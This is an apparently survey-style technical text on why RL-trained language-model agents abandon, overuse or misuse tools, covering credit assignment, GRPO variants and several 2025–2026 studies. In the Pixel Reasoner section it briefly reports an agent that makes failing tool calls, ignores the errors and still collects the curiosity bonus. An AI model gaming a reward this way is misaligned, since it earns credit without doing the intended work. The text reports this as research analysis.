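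The test used 279 problems, so differences of less than a point mean little, and 40 updates may have been too few for a slow recovery. The models had also collapsed because a reward for confidence pushed them toward short, confident answers, and the restart removed that reward. By contrast, an agent that avoids a room because it acts badly there faces the same rewards as before when training resumes. The key-and-hammer runs that failed and then continued unchanged are a closer comparison, and most of them went on to succeed.

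### When lock-in is permanent

Lock-in is strictly permanent only if something stops the agent from sampling the better action often enough, however long training lasts. An update rule with too high a committal rate can do this, and so can shared parameters, as in the extension of the door example. A sampling rule can also do it by excluding an action outright, as with the three-token limit that Dilkes and colleagues used. Once a token drops out of the top three, it has zero probability of being sampled, and the guarantees for the ordinary gradient no longer apply. The token can return only if updates on other text happen to raise it back into the top three.

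Otherwise lock-in is a matter of how much training remains. If $M$ attempts are left, the agent enters with probability $p$, and it then chooses well with probability $q$, the expected number of successes is at most about

$$M\,p\,q,$$

unless $p$ or $q$ improves. With 100,000 attempts left, a visit rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of the good action, that comes to a single success, and the 99 or so failures around it would push the visit rate down further. For that run, the policy is locked in.

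The right remedy depends on why the agent still avoids the good action. If recovery is just slow, more attempts will help, as will putting the agent in the state more often or teaching it the action elsewhere. If the sampling rule excludes the action, or the update rule commits to another action too quickly, the trainer has to change that rule, because the agent may never try the good action however long it trains under it.

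## Why does one reward for a whole attempt discourage the good steps in it?

Each of the two choices the agent made at the door had its own advantage. A language-model agent may make dozens of choices in one attempt, but GRPO gives every token the agent wrote the same advantage, based on a single reward. If the agent runs the right search and then makes an arithmetic mistake, the update makes both less likely. Researchers call working out how much each step contributed *credit assignment*. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods that address it in language models.

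### Good steps in failed attempts

Failed attempts contain many good steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), human experts labeled every step in 1,000 attempts by five models as correct, neutral or incorrect.

| Task set | Correct steps in failed attempts | Incorrect steps in successful attempts | Steps per failed attempt | Steps per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
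| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 25.5% | 14.0% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 12.4% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 64.3% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 8.0% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

These figures probably understate how many steps were good, because the experts also marked steps as incorrect if they depended on an earlier error, even if those steps were sensible given what the agent believed.

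Sometimes an attempt fails almost entirely because of one step. *TRACE* (2026) estimates the credit due to each turn. In one example, a search agent's six turns received +1.47, +0.13, +1.49, 0, −4.83 and −0.78. The agent had found the right answer early on but abandoned it in the fifth turn. GRPO would have given all six turns the same negative weight.

The same action can also appear in both successful and failed attempts at one question, so a single update pushes it in opposite directions. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *TAPO* that more than half of the tool calls in failed attempts resembled a call in a successful attempt at the same question. They counted calls as similar by a fairly loose standard, and one of their three tools, image search, takes no parameters, so any two uses of it on the same question match.

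### When the errors average out

Shared credit is right on average over successes and failures, even though it pushes the same step in opposite directions. Suppose half of all attempts at a question succeed, but the rate is 60 percent among those that include a certain search. If the weight is the reward minus 0.5, the search gets +0.5 in 60 of every 100 attempts that use it and −0.5 in the other 40. The average is +0.1, which is the search's true advantage. Dong and colleagues describe the negative weight as a biased estimate, but their calculation covers only the failed attempts.

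It is very noisy, though. In this example, the agent must use the search about 100 times before the average is two standard errors above zero. With only eight uses, failures outnumber successes about 17 percent of the time, and the update then discourages a helpful search.

Sampling more attempts doesn't help if the agent usually follows a good step with a bad one. An agent that runs the right search but then misreads the results nine times out of ten gets little reward from searching. As in the door example, even perfect estimates of each step's advantage would then discourage the search.

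### When tool calls receive negative total credit

In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), an agent works in turns, and in each turn it writes some reasoning and then either a tool call or an answer. A tool call is text in a fixed format that a program executes, such as Python code. The training method, multi-turn GRPO, counts an attempt's reward once for every turn when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. The paper derives a condition under which the negative weights on tool calls outweigh the positive ones.

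Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Let the successful attempts in a group contain $M^+$ turns in total and the failed ones $M^-$. Their advantages are then

$$A^+ = \sqrt{M^-/M^+}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{M^+/M^-}.$$

Let $m_i$ be the number of tokens that attempt $i$ spends on tool calls, and let $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ be the average number of such tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts. Adding up the advantages over all tool tokens gives

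$$\sum_i m_i A_i = \sqrt{M^+M^-}\,\big(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-\big).$$

The total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than successful ones. The proportion of successes affects the total's size but not its sign.

For example, a group might contain three successful attempts with 2 turns and 10 tool tokens each, and one failed attempt with 4 turns and 60 tool tokens. With each attempt counted once per turn, the advantages are 0.816 for the successes and −1.225 for the failure. The successes contribute $30 \times 0.816 = 24.5$ and the failure contributes $60 \times (-1.225) = -73.5$, so the total is −49 even though three of the four attempts succeeded. If the failed attempt had used 20 tool tokens, all four attempts would have had 5 per turn and the total would have been zero. Ordinary GRPO, which counts each attempt once, gives advantages of 0.577 and −1.732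 and a total of about −87, so counting by turns makes the total less negative in this case.

The total would equal the net push on tool calls if every tool token moved the parameters in the same direction. In practice, different tokens move them in different directions, and the effect of an update also depends on what else the model might have written. A negative total is therefore a sign that training may weaken some general tendency to use tools well, but it doesn't prove that tool calls will become rarer.

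### Long attempts and retries

Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones. In the dataset that accompanies *ReCast* (2026), they average 25.9 steps, compared with 17.2 for successes. If the trainer averages the update over all the tokens in a batch, an attempt with ten times as many tokens counts ten times as much. Averaging within each attempt first makes all attempts count equally.

Suppose the three successes in the example above are 100 tokens long and the failure is 1,200. The average tool credit is +0.046 if every attempt has equal weight, but −0.033 if every token does. In the main training run of *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, switching from equal weight per attempt to equal weight per token turned total tool credit from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of 500 batches, and from negative to positive in only 1 percent.

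The paper calls this amplification relative to weighting every attempt equally. But the policy gradient sums the terms for every token without dividing by the attempt's length, so it is closer to weighting every token equally. Weighting attempts equally would protect tool calls partly by penalizing long failures less, regardless of why they were long.

Retries add to the imbalance. At the end of the main run, the agent called the tool again after 89.4 percent of first calls that failed to execute, but after only 11.9 percent of those that worked. Each retry adds tool tokens to an attempt that is already going badly. If the final answer is wrong, a retry that fixes the code gets the same negative weight as the failed call it corrected.

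This does not necessarily teach the agent to stop retrying. Suppose that after an error the agent retries with probability 0.89 and gives up with probability 0.11, and that the attempt fails either way, with an advantage of −1.225. Each retry lowers the logit for retrying by $1.225 \times 0.11$ times the learning rate, while giving up raises it by $1.225 \times 0.89$ times the learning rate. The increase is larger, but retries are more frequent by the same factor, so the two effects cancel on average. In a small batch they may not cancel, and shared parameters can spread the imbalance to other tool calls.

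### Worse tool calls, but not fewer

The main run trained a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a Python tool. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose to 39.0 percent after 200 updates, then fell to 26.6 percent after 500. A comparison model without tools scored 35 percent.

| | Updates 1–200 | Updates 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use the tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
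| Tool calls that execute successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Tool calls per successful attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Tool calls per failed attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, successful minus failed | −24 | −122 |

The agent used the tool about as often as before, but its calls got worse. Negative credit could explain this, since training discouraged working code whenever the final answer was wrong. But the broken calls could also have made the total credit more negative, because they lead to retries, which put more tool tokens into failed attempts. The table is consistent with either explanation, and the two effects could reinforce each other.

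Tool use itself declined in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained with another method, ReTool. Despite an instruction in the prompt to run Python at least once, the model used the tool in an average of only 1.5 percent of attempts over the first 100 updates. This did not lower its training accuracy, which was 49.2 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for a model that used the tool in 75.8 percent of attempts.

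### Transition-Aware Credit Assignment

The model that kept using the tool was trained with the paper's correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), which adds three things to multi-turn GRPO:

- **Advantage Projection** acts when the average advantage over a group's tool tokens is negative, and adds enough to each one to bring the average to zero. In the example above, it adds 0.544, so tool tokens get 1.361 in the successful attempts and −0.680 in the failed one.
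- **Decision Contrast** compares the average rewards of attempts at the same problem with and without the tool. It adds the difference to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. The adjustment is smaller when either kind of attempt is rare.
- **Supervised Replay** stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context.

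The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 13.6% | 15.2% |

With the smallest Qwen model, TACA also raised the success rate on WebShop, the simulated online store, from 56.8 to 67.2 percent. The paper leaves variation between training seeds to future work, so it is unclear how much these gains would change from run to run.

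Decision Contrast follows the measured rewards and can favor either choice, but Advantage Projection and Supervised Replay favor tools. If the agent opens a tool call with probability $p$, adding $b$ to the advantage of doing so adds $b\,p(1-p)$ to the average gradient of that logit, as would a bonus reward of $b$ for opening a call. Inside the call, adding $b$ to the advantage of whichever token the model writes has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none. So Advantage Projection acts roughly like a bonus for using tools, applied only when their total credit is negative. Supervised Replay favors tools because it stores successful tool calls but not successful direct answers.

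Another comparison suggests that TACA does more than remove a bias. Dr. GRPO, which removes two known distortions from GRPO's normalization, averaged 29.0 percent on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 0.4 points above multi-turn GRPO, while TACA gained 4.6 points. Removing any one of TACA's parts lowered its score by 2.7 to 3.0 points.

A preference for tools can still be useful. TACA's training accuracy was no better than ReTool's, but it scored 8.4 percent on the harder problems of the AIME 2024 competition, while ReTool scored 3.8 percent. The extra credit kept the agent practicing with a tool that added little to its training reward but helped on these problems.

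Dong and colleagues use a more cautious correction. If a tool call in a failed attempt resembles calls in successful attempts, they reduce its penalty but never let its advantage rise above zero. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven search benchmarks from 56.3 to 59.6 percent. When the correction was stronger, removing this cap at zero made entropy grow out of control and lowered average accuracy from 59.7 to 59.1 percent.

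Even this correction favors tool use somewhat. Suppose a search makes no difference to the outcome and appears equally often in successes, weighted +0.5, and failures, weighted −0.5. Its average credit should be zero, but halving the penalty raises it to +0.125, so training makes the useless search more common.

### The Thinking-Acting Gap

In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe a different obstacle, which is that the agent makes too few successful tool calls to learn from. They trained models that answer questions about images and can run Python, search the web or zoom in. A model can revise its reasoning as it writes, but a small mistake in a tool call can change the result completely, and the models had much less training in tool use than in reasoning. The researchers call this difference between reasoning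 and tool use the *Thinking-Acting Gap*.

Under GRPO, the share of attempts that used a tool stayed between 20 and 35 percent throughout training. The starting rate of 27 percent probably reflects the examples the models first learned from, about a quarter of which contained a tool call. Among groups of eight attempts in which some used a tool, all the attempts with tools failed in about 40 percent of groups, and all the attempts without tools failed in about 25 percent.

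Part of this difference could come from the size of the subgroups. At a tool-use rate of 30 percent, a group of eight contains two or three attempts with tools and five or six without. If every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25 percent of the time, while six would all fail less than 2 percent of the time. The agent may also use tools more on harder questions. So the percentages alone don't show that the agent is worse at using tools than at reasoning without them.

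Suppose two of eight attempts use a tool and fail, for whatever reason, and three of the other six succeed. The two tool-using attempts each get an advantage of −0.77. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. No tool call gets positive credit in either case, even if a slightly different call would have worked.

### Resampling the tool call

Agent Explorative Policy Optimization (AXPO) searches for that better call. When every tool-using attempt in a group fails, the trainer can take the reasoning from one of them, up to the marker that opens the tool call, and have the model continue from there four more times. The trainer starts with the calls in which the model was least confident, and the extra attempts add at most 25 percent to the total. It computes advantages separately within each set of four. The original reasoning gets a reward of 1 if any of the four succeeds.

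This uses the extra attempts more efficiently because all of them contain a tool call. If the agent uses a tool in 30 percent of attempts and succeeds in 20 percent of those, four fresh attempts have a 22 percent chance of including a successful tool call. Four continuations with the same 20 percent success rate have a 59 percent chance. In practice, the rate was lower because AXPO continues from attempts that have already failed, and about 12 percent of the failed subgroups gained a success at each training step.

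Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 51.8 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 58.8 to 60.2 for the 4-billion model and from 60.5 to 62.3 for the 8-billion model. Repeated evaluations of the largest AXPO model had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

Kang and colleagues also compared alternatives on four of the benchmarks, using the largest model. GRPO scored 51.9 percent and AXPO scored 53.9. Doubling GRPO's number of attempts raised its score only to 52.4. Adding a fixed bonus for tool calls instead lowered it to 50.8, so a simple preference for tools doesn't explain AXPO's gain.

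AXPO does add a preference, however, through its reward for the original reasoning. Suppose a group has one tool-using attempt, and any tool call that follows its reasoning succeeds with probability $p$. If the trainer always resamples after a failure, the reasoning gets a reward of 1 whenever at least one of five tries succeeds, which has probability

$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 0.41, so the reasoning gets about four times the credit its current value justifies. The agent at the door would start to favor entering once its chance of choosing the good action reached 13 percent, rather than 50 percent. The extra credit counters learned avoidance and seems to matter in practice, because accuracy fell to 51.4 percent without it. But it can also encourage tool calls that rarely help.

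The benchmarks show signs of both better tool use and unnecessary tool use. All figures are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, AXPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, AXPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, VisualProbe | 99.1 | 100.0 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| 8 billion, HR-Bench-4K | 73.0 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| 8 billion, Math-VR | 7.6 | 29.1 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| 4 billion, DynaMath | 27.7 | 96.2 | 77.2 | 76.4 |

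On VisualProbe, which asks about small details in large images, both agents nearly always used a tool. AXPO's higher accuracy there therefore cannot come from more frequent tool use, and most likely comes from better tool calls. On DynaMath, a set of generated mathematics problems, AXPO more than tripled the smaller model's tool use without improving its accuracy.

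## Do trained agents give up tools they could have learned to use?

An agent with access to a tool can answer directly, using skills it already has, or call the tool and act on the result, which a model with little practice does badly. If its tool use falls during training, it may have learned to avoid the tool before learning to use it well. But agents also drop tools they don't need, and the number of tool calls falls in both cases, so the count alone can't distinguish them.

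### Visual operations that die out

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in both images and text, to answer questions about pictures and videos. The model could reason in text from what it was first shown, or call one of two visual operations, which enlarge part of an image or select frames from a video.

Before training, the model used these operations in 20.2 percent of attempts. Of those attempts, 23.2 percent ended in a correct answer, compared with 49.5 percent of attempts that used text alone. The call produced an error in about 4 out of 10 attempts that used an operation.

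Su and colleagues therefore gave the model a *warm start* by training it on worked examples, with supervision, before reinforcement learning. Of the 7,500 examples, 5,500 used visual operations. Some of these included calls that enlarged the wrong region, followed by corrections. The team left the wrong calls out of the loss so that the model learned to recover from them without learning to make them.

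GRPO training followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The share of attempts that used a visual operation fell from about 55 percent to zero in 240 updates.

Su and colleagues call this a *learning trap* and give two causes. The model was still worse at visual operations than at text reasoning, so attempts that used visual operations earned less reward. Many training questions also didn't require a closer look, so text reasoning was a good alternative. In the door example, the first cause corresponds to a low chance of taking the good action in the room, and the second to a decent reward for staying out.

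### Paying the agent to keep trying

Their remedy is a *curiosity bonus*. For an attempt $y$ at question $x$, the new reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \alpha\,\max\big(H-\rho(x),\,0\big)\,u(y) + \beta\,\min\big(N-n(y),\,0\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\rho(x)$ is the share of attempts at the question that use an operation, $u(y)$ is 1 if this attempt uses one and 0 if not, and $n(y)$ is the number of operations it uses. Su and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $H = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $N = 1$. The bonus disappears once 30 percent of attempts at a question use an operation, and every operation after the first carries a penalty of 0.05.

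If only one of eight attempts at a question uses an operation, that attempt gets a bonus of $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.125)$, or about 0.09. This is small next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong, the attempt with the bonus gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Without the bonus, the group would contribute no update.

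With the bonus, use of the operations fell for the first 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to about 80 percent. Over the same period, attempts that used the operations narrowed the gap in accuracy with those that didn't. One would expect this if the bonus kept the agent practicing until the operations became worth using. The bonus gives no reward above 30 percent use, so it doesn't directly explain the rise beyond that level.

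The table shows percent accuracy on tests of small details in large images (V*), counting (TallyQA), video (MVBench) and infographics (InfographicVQA). InfographicVQA gives partial credit for near matches.

| Training | V* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Warm start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
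| Full method without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Full method without the warm start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Full method without correction examples | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

The full method beat the version without the bonus on all four tests, by an average of 2.5 points, which is evidence that the agent trained without the bonus had given up something useful. But that agent still gained 5 points over the warm start while abandoning the operations, so about two thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning didn't depend on them. Some of the remaining third may not depend on them either, since the bonus also creates differences in reward within groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

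The agent that had seen no correction examples called the operations more often as training went on, but a growing share of the calls failed. It learned to ignore the error messages and answer from text, and it still received the bonus.

Without the warm start, use of the operations fell from about 20 percent to zero, apparently even with the bonus. In the door model, an agent that starts out entering 20 percent of the time, succeeds inside 23 percent of the time and earns 0.5 by staying out would drop to about 11 percent and then recover. The real model may have done worse because it learned to use the operations more slowly than the door agent learns the good action. Or the operations may never have been worth much more than text on most of these questions, whereas an agent that masters the room earns twice what it would by staying out.

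### Higher accuracy with fewer calls

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with Mini-o3, another 7-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to use its zoom tool through supervised training and reinforcement learning. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships in photographs, such as which of two objects a man is facing, and tested it on the 5,250 questions of 3DSRBench. Before this further training, the agent scored 54.5 percent and used the tool in about 20 percent of attempts.

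| Further training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Same, with the tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Extra reward for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularization | 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy regularization, with the tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Under the ordinary reward, tool use fell to about 2 percent by update 80 while accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favors direct answers because they are shorter and have fewer steps that can go wrong. They had already removed two possible biases against long attempts by excluding attempts that ran out of turns, instead of counting them as failures, and by using a loss that doesn't favor short responses the way GRPO's does. Tool use still collapsed, and it collapsed again on a larger set of 6,000 questions, where it started at about 40 percent.

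An agent that used the tool in every attempt finished only 0.7 points ahead, which suggests that abandoning the tool was not a serious mistake. The most accurate agent also stopped using the tool. It was trained with entropy regularization, here an entropy bonus that applies only when entropy falls below a target. A later section covers this and other ways to sustain exploration.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that an agent that gives up a tool has missed a better way of acting, but they don't show that the tool was useless. Kim and colleagues think it served as *scaffolding*, which helps the model learn but isn't needed later. In the door example, time spent in the room would improve what the agent does outside. The policy gradient doesn't include this benefit, because the benefit doesn't appear in the reward for the attempt that produced it.

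The 1.1-point drop from banning the tool is weak support for this idea, since two training runs could easily differ by that much. The effect of entropy regularization is stronger evidence. It raised the score by 3.7 points when the tool was available and lowered it by 0.3 when the tool was banned, so the extra exploration seems to have helped only when the agent could explore with the tool. Applying it for just the first 60 updates still gave 62.5 percent, which fits the idea that early experience mattered most. However, the 62.9 percent is the best score during training, so it somewhat overstates performance.

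The agent that always zoomed in may also have practiced with too little variety. When Kim and colleagues sampled 50 attempts per question, its crops overlapped one another about as much as those of the agent with the ordinary reward (0.557 and 0.554, where 1 means identical). With entropy regularization, the overlap was 0.494. In one example, the agent with the ordinary reward cropped only a man's upper body, while the more exploratory agent also cropped the stroller that the question asked about.

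They also tried the curiosity bonus of Su and colleagues. Tool use rose to nearly 100 percent within 20 updates, but accuracy improved only marginally. Here, too, use climbed far beyond the level at which the bonus falls to zero. So the later rise in use in Pixel Reasoner doesn't by itself prove that the operations had become useful, and the narrowing gap in accuracy is better evidence.

### Tools that agents outgrow and tools they keep

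The effect of training on tool use varies greatly between tasks. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used one software framework to train agents on six kinds of task. An agent that wrote SQL database queries could run them and check the results before answering, but after several dozen training updates it ran far fewer queries. Another agent, which answered difficult questions by searching the web, searched much more as training progressed.

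Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SQL agent learned to predict what simple queries would return, so it no longer needed to run them. The search agent couldn't do the same because web pages contain too much information for a model to memorize. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation by training an SQL agent without the ability to run queries. The trained SQL agent scored 83.9 percent on a standard test, matching a specialized system, so dropping the tool calls doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much.

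The SQL agent's low tool use has a different cause from that in the door example, where the reward for staying out is fixed at 0.5. As the SQL agent's skill grew, answering directly earned it more reward, so a tool that had been useful earlier lost its advantage.

One visual agent stopped using its tools within a few updates unless its reward included terms besides accuracy. It scored 82.7 percent on V* with those terms and 78.8 percent without them. The finding agrees with Pixel Reasoner, but three people worked on both papers, so the support isn't fully independent.

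Training can also lead an agent to use a tool too much. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with Python, rewarding only correct answers. The average number of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They followed the ReTool method, which was also used to train the smaller model in the previous section that almost stopped using Python. The same method can therefore increase or reduce tool use.

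They derive a condition for when a call is worth making. If $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of using the tool and $\lambda$ the weight that training puts on cost, the agent should use the tool when

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{tool}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C.$$

A reward for correctness alone sets $\lambda$ to zero, so any number of calls is worthwhile if it improves accuracy even slightly. To test this account, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per call for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the agent solves a problem 80 percent of the time without calls, five calls increase the expected reward only if they raise the success rate above about 91 percent. If it solves the problem 10 percent of the time, the threshold is about 11.4 percent. The penalty therefore discourages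 calls mainly on easy problems.

| Test | Calls, correctness only | Calls, with penalty | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |

On school mathematics, the agent gave up nearly all its tool calls and its score did not fall, so avoiding the tool was right. On AIME 2024, its score fell by about 4 points, which could be chance or could mean that some of the missing calls would have been useful.

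### Better at using the tool, or just better?

A model that scores higher after training with a tool may have learned to use the tool, or it may have become better at the task itself. To find out which, Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested models throughout training, both with and without access to a zoom tool (*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with this tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They rewarded only correct answers.

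Let $F$ be the event that the model gets a question wrong without the tool, $S$ the event that it gets the question right without the tool, and $c$ the event that it calls the tool when it is available. Through its calls, the tool changes accuracy by

$$P(F)\,P(c\mid F)\,P(\text{right}\mid c,F)\;-\;P(S)\,P(c\mid S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid c,S).$$

The first term counts wrong answers that a tool call fixes, and the second counts right answers that a tool call spoils. Two similar terms cover answers that change even when the model makes no call, because merely describing the tool in the prompt can affect what the model writes.

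Most of the improvement came from better accuracy without the tool. Changes in the tool's effect made up 30 percent of the total change in accuracy over training for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL. Training also did more to stop tool calls from spoiling right answers than to make them fix wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues then trained both models without the tool. When tested without it, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4 percent after this training and 63.6 percent after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8 and 68.1 percent, respectively. So practice with the tool had no lasting benefit for unaided answers, which is evidence against scaffolding as a general effect. However, Kim and colleagues found their clearest evidence of scaffolding only with entropy regularization, which this experiment didn't use.

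Here the model kept making useful tool calls without a warm start or a bonus, whereas in Pixel Reasoner the calls died out. Pixel Reasoner started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL. About 80 percent of the training questions here came from collections built mainly around high-resolution images, where a closer look often helps. This supports the view that an agent abandons a tool more readily when it can answer most of its training questions without it. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the choice of questions may not fully explain the result.

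The failures that remained look more like harmful avoidance. On three of the tests, the trained Qwen2.5-VL still failed 370 questions that it had failed before training, with or without the tool. It did not call the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed in for 82 of them.

It is less certain whether a call would have led to a correct answer. On the other 99 questions, the model zoomed in and still failed. In 52 cases it chose the wrong region, in 37 it misread the right one, and in 10 the detail was hard to see even when enlarged. With this level of skill, many of the calls the model didn't make would probably have failed too. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more often, both where it was needed and where it wasn't, so calls corrected more wrong answers but also made more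 right answers wrong.

### A test for harmful avoidance

To tell whether an agent was wrong to give up a tool, one needs three measurements for each type of question:

- **Visit rate:** how often the agent uses the tool when it is free to choose.
- **Success given a visit:** how often it succeeds with the tool at its present level of skill, compared with how often it succeeds without it.
- **Success after practice:** how often it succeeds with the tool after being made to use it and allowed to learn, compared with an agent that has had the same amount of training without it.

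The comparisons have to use the same questions, and the experimenter has to decide when the agent uses the tool, because an agent that is free to choose may save the tool for hard questions.

The agent's success with the tool at its present skill corresponds to the present value in the door example, and its success after practice is an estimate of the best value. If the agent is using the tool less and less, there are four possibilities.

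| At present skill | After practice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool does worse | Tool does no better | The agent is right to avoid the tool |
| Tool does worse | Tool does better | Harmful learned avoidance |
| Tool does better | Tool does better | The update is at fault, for example through negative tool credit |
| Tool does better | Tool does no better | The agent is outgrowing the tool |

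Averages over all questions can hide the answer. Let $v^*(x)$ be the success rate with the tool after practice on questions of type $x$, $w^*(x)$ the rate without it after equal training, and $k$ the cost of using it, in the same units. An agent that never uses the tool loses

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(v^*(x) - w^*(x) - k,\ 0\big)\big]$$

compared with one that uses it only where it helps. Suppose the tool raises success from 20 to 70 percent on a fifth of questions and lowers it from 80 to 60 percent on the rest, at no cost. Never using it gives 68 percent and always using it gives 62 percent, so the agent seems right to drop it. Using it selectively gives 78 percent. The agent that used its tool in every attempt in the study by Kim and colleagues therefore doesn't reveal what a selective agent could have achieved.

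The test is also better at proving harm than at ruling it out. If practice makes the tool worthwhile, the agent lost out by not learning to use it, but if the tool still isn't worthwhile, the practice may have been too short or too repetitive.

All these studies tracked how often agents used their tools, but covered the other measurements unevenly. Su and colleagues came closest to covering all three, since they tracked success with and without the operations and used a bonus to keep the agent practicing. But their agent chose which questions to use the operations on, and they didn't test the finished agent with the operations removed. Ma and colleagues compared the same questions with and without the tool, but let the model decide whether to call it. Kim and colleagues raised tool use to 100 percent for most of a run and trained a separate agent with no tool, but didn't report success with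 the tool separately. Jiang and colleagues mainly reported trends in use. Zeng and colleagues instead discouraged tool calls and checked whether accuracy fell.

The most direct evidence on the effect of practice comes from *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). Its method, ToolsRL, also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the first 200 updates, it rewards the model only for using visual tools correctly, such as enlarging the right region or turning a rotated page upright. For the next 200, it rewards only correct answers and lets the model decide whether to use the tools.

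| Test | Answer reward only | Tool practice first |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated and flipped documents | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| Infographics at reduced resolution | 60.2 | 71.0 |
| Small details in large images (VisualProbe) | 41.9 | 46.5 |
| Rotated and flipped infographics | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Tables | 70.6 | 70.2 |

The model that trained on answers alone often skipped the tools. This probably hurt its performance on rotated documents, where it scored almost 15 points lower than the model that had practiced first, but it did not hurt performance on tables. Rewarding tool use and correct answers together from the start gave a score of only 58.1 on rotated documents, because the model tended to rely on text instead. The model apparently needed to practice with the tools before it had the option of answering without them.

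However, besides making the model use the tools, the practice stage gave it the correct regions and rotations, which it would have had to discover under ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also didn't report how the finished model performed without tools, so some of the gain could come from better reading rather than better tool use.

An agent can become locked into using a tool, just as it can become locked into avoiding one. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found that common training methods produced very few attempts without a tool call. Training then has almost nothing to compare the calls with, so it gives little indication of whether the agent could manage without the tool.

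Their method, EAPO, disables the tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts. It also reduces the reward for unnecessary calls. If a share $d$ of the group's attempts fail, an attempt with $m$ more calls than the most economical correct attempt has its reward multiplied by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta m},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On easy questions $d$ is close to 0, so extra calls are expensive. On hard questions it is close to 1, and the agent can explore with the tools almost for free.

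A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6 on four question-answering tests when trained with EAPO, compared with 46.8 when trained with GRPO, and it made fewer tool calls per question (2.08 compared with 2.87). On mathematics, accuracy was 63.5 percent with EAPO and 60.2 percent with GRPO, with about one call per problem under either method. EAPO also changes how much weight individual tokens receive, so the attempts without tools may not account for all of the improvement.

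## Do trained agents stop looking for information?

An agent that needs information has to ask a useful question and then use the answer well. As with the model that revises its own answers, the benefit of the first step depends on the agent's skill at the second. An agent that uses answers badly gets little reward for asking good questions, and if it stops asking them, it can't practice using the answers.

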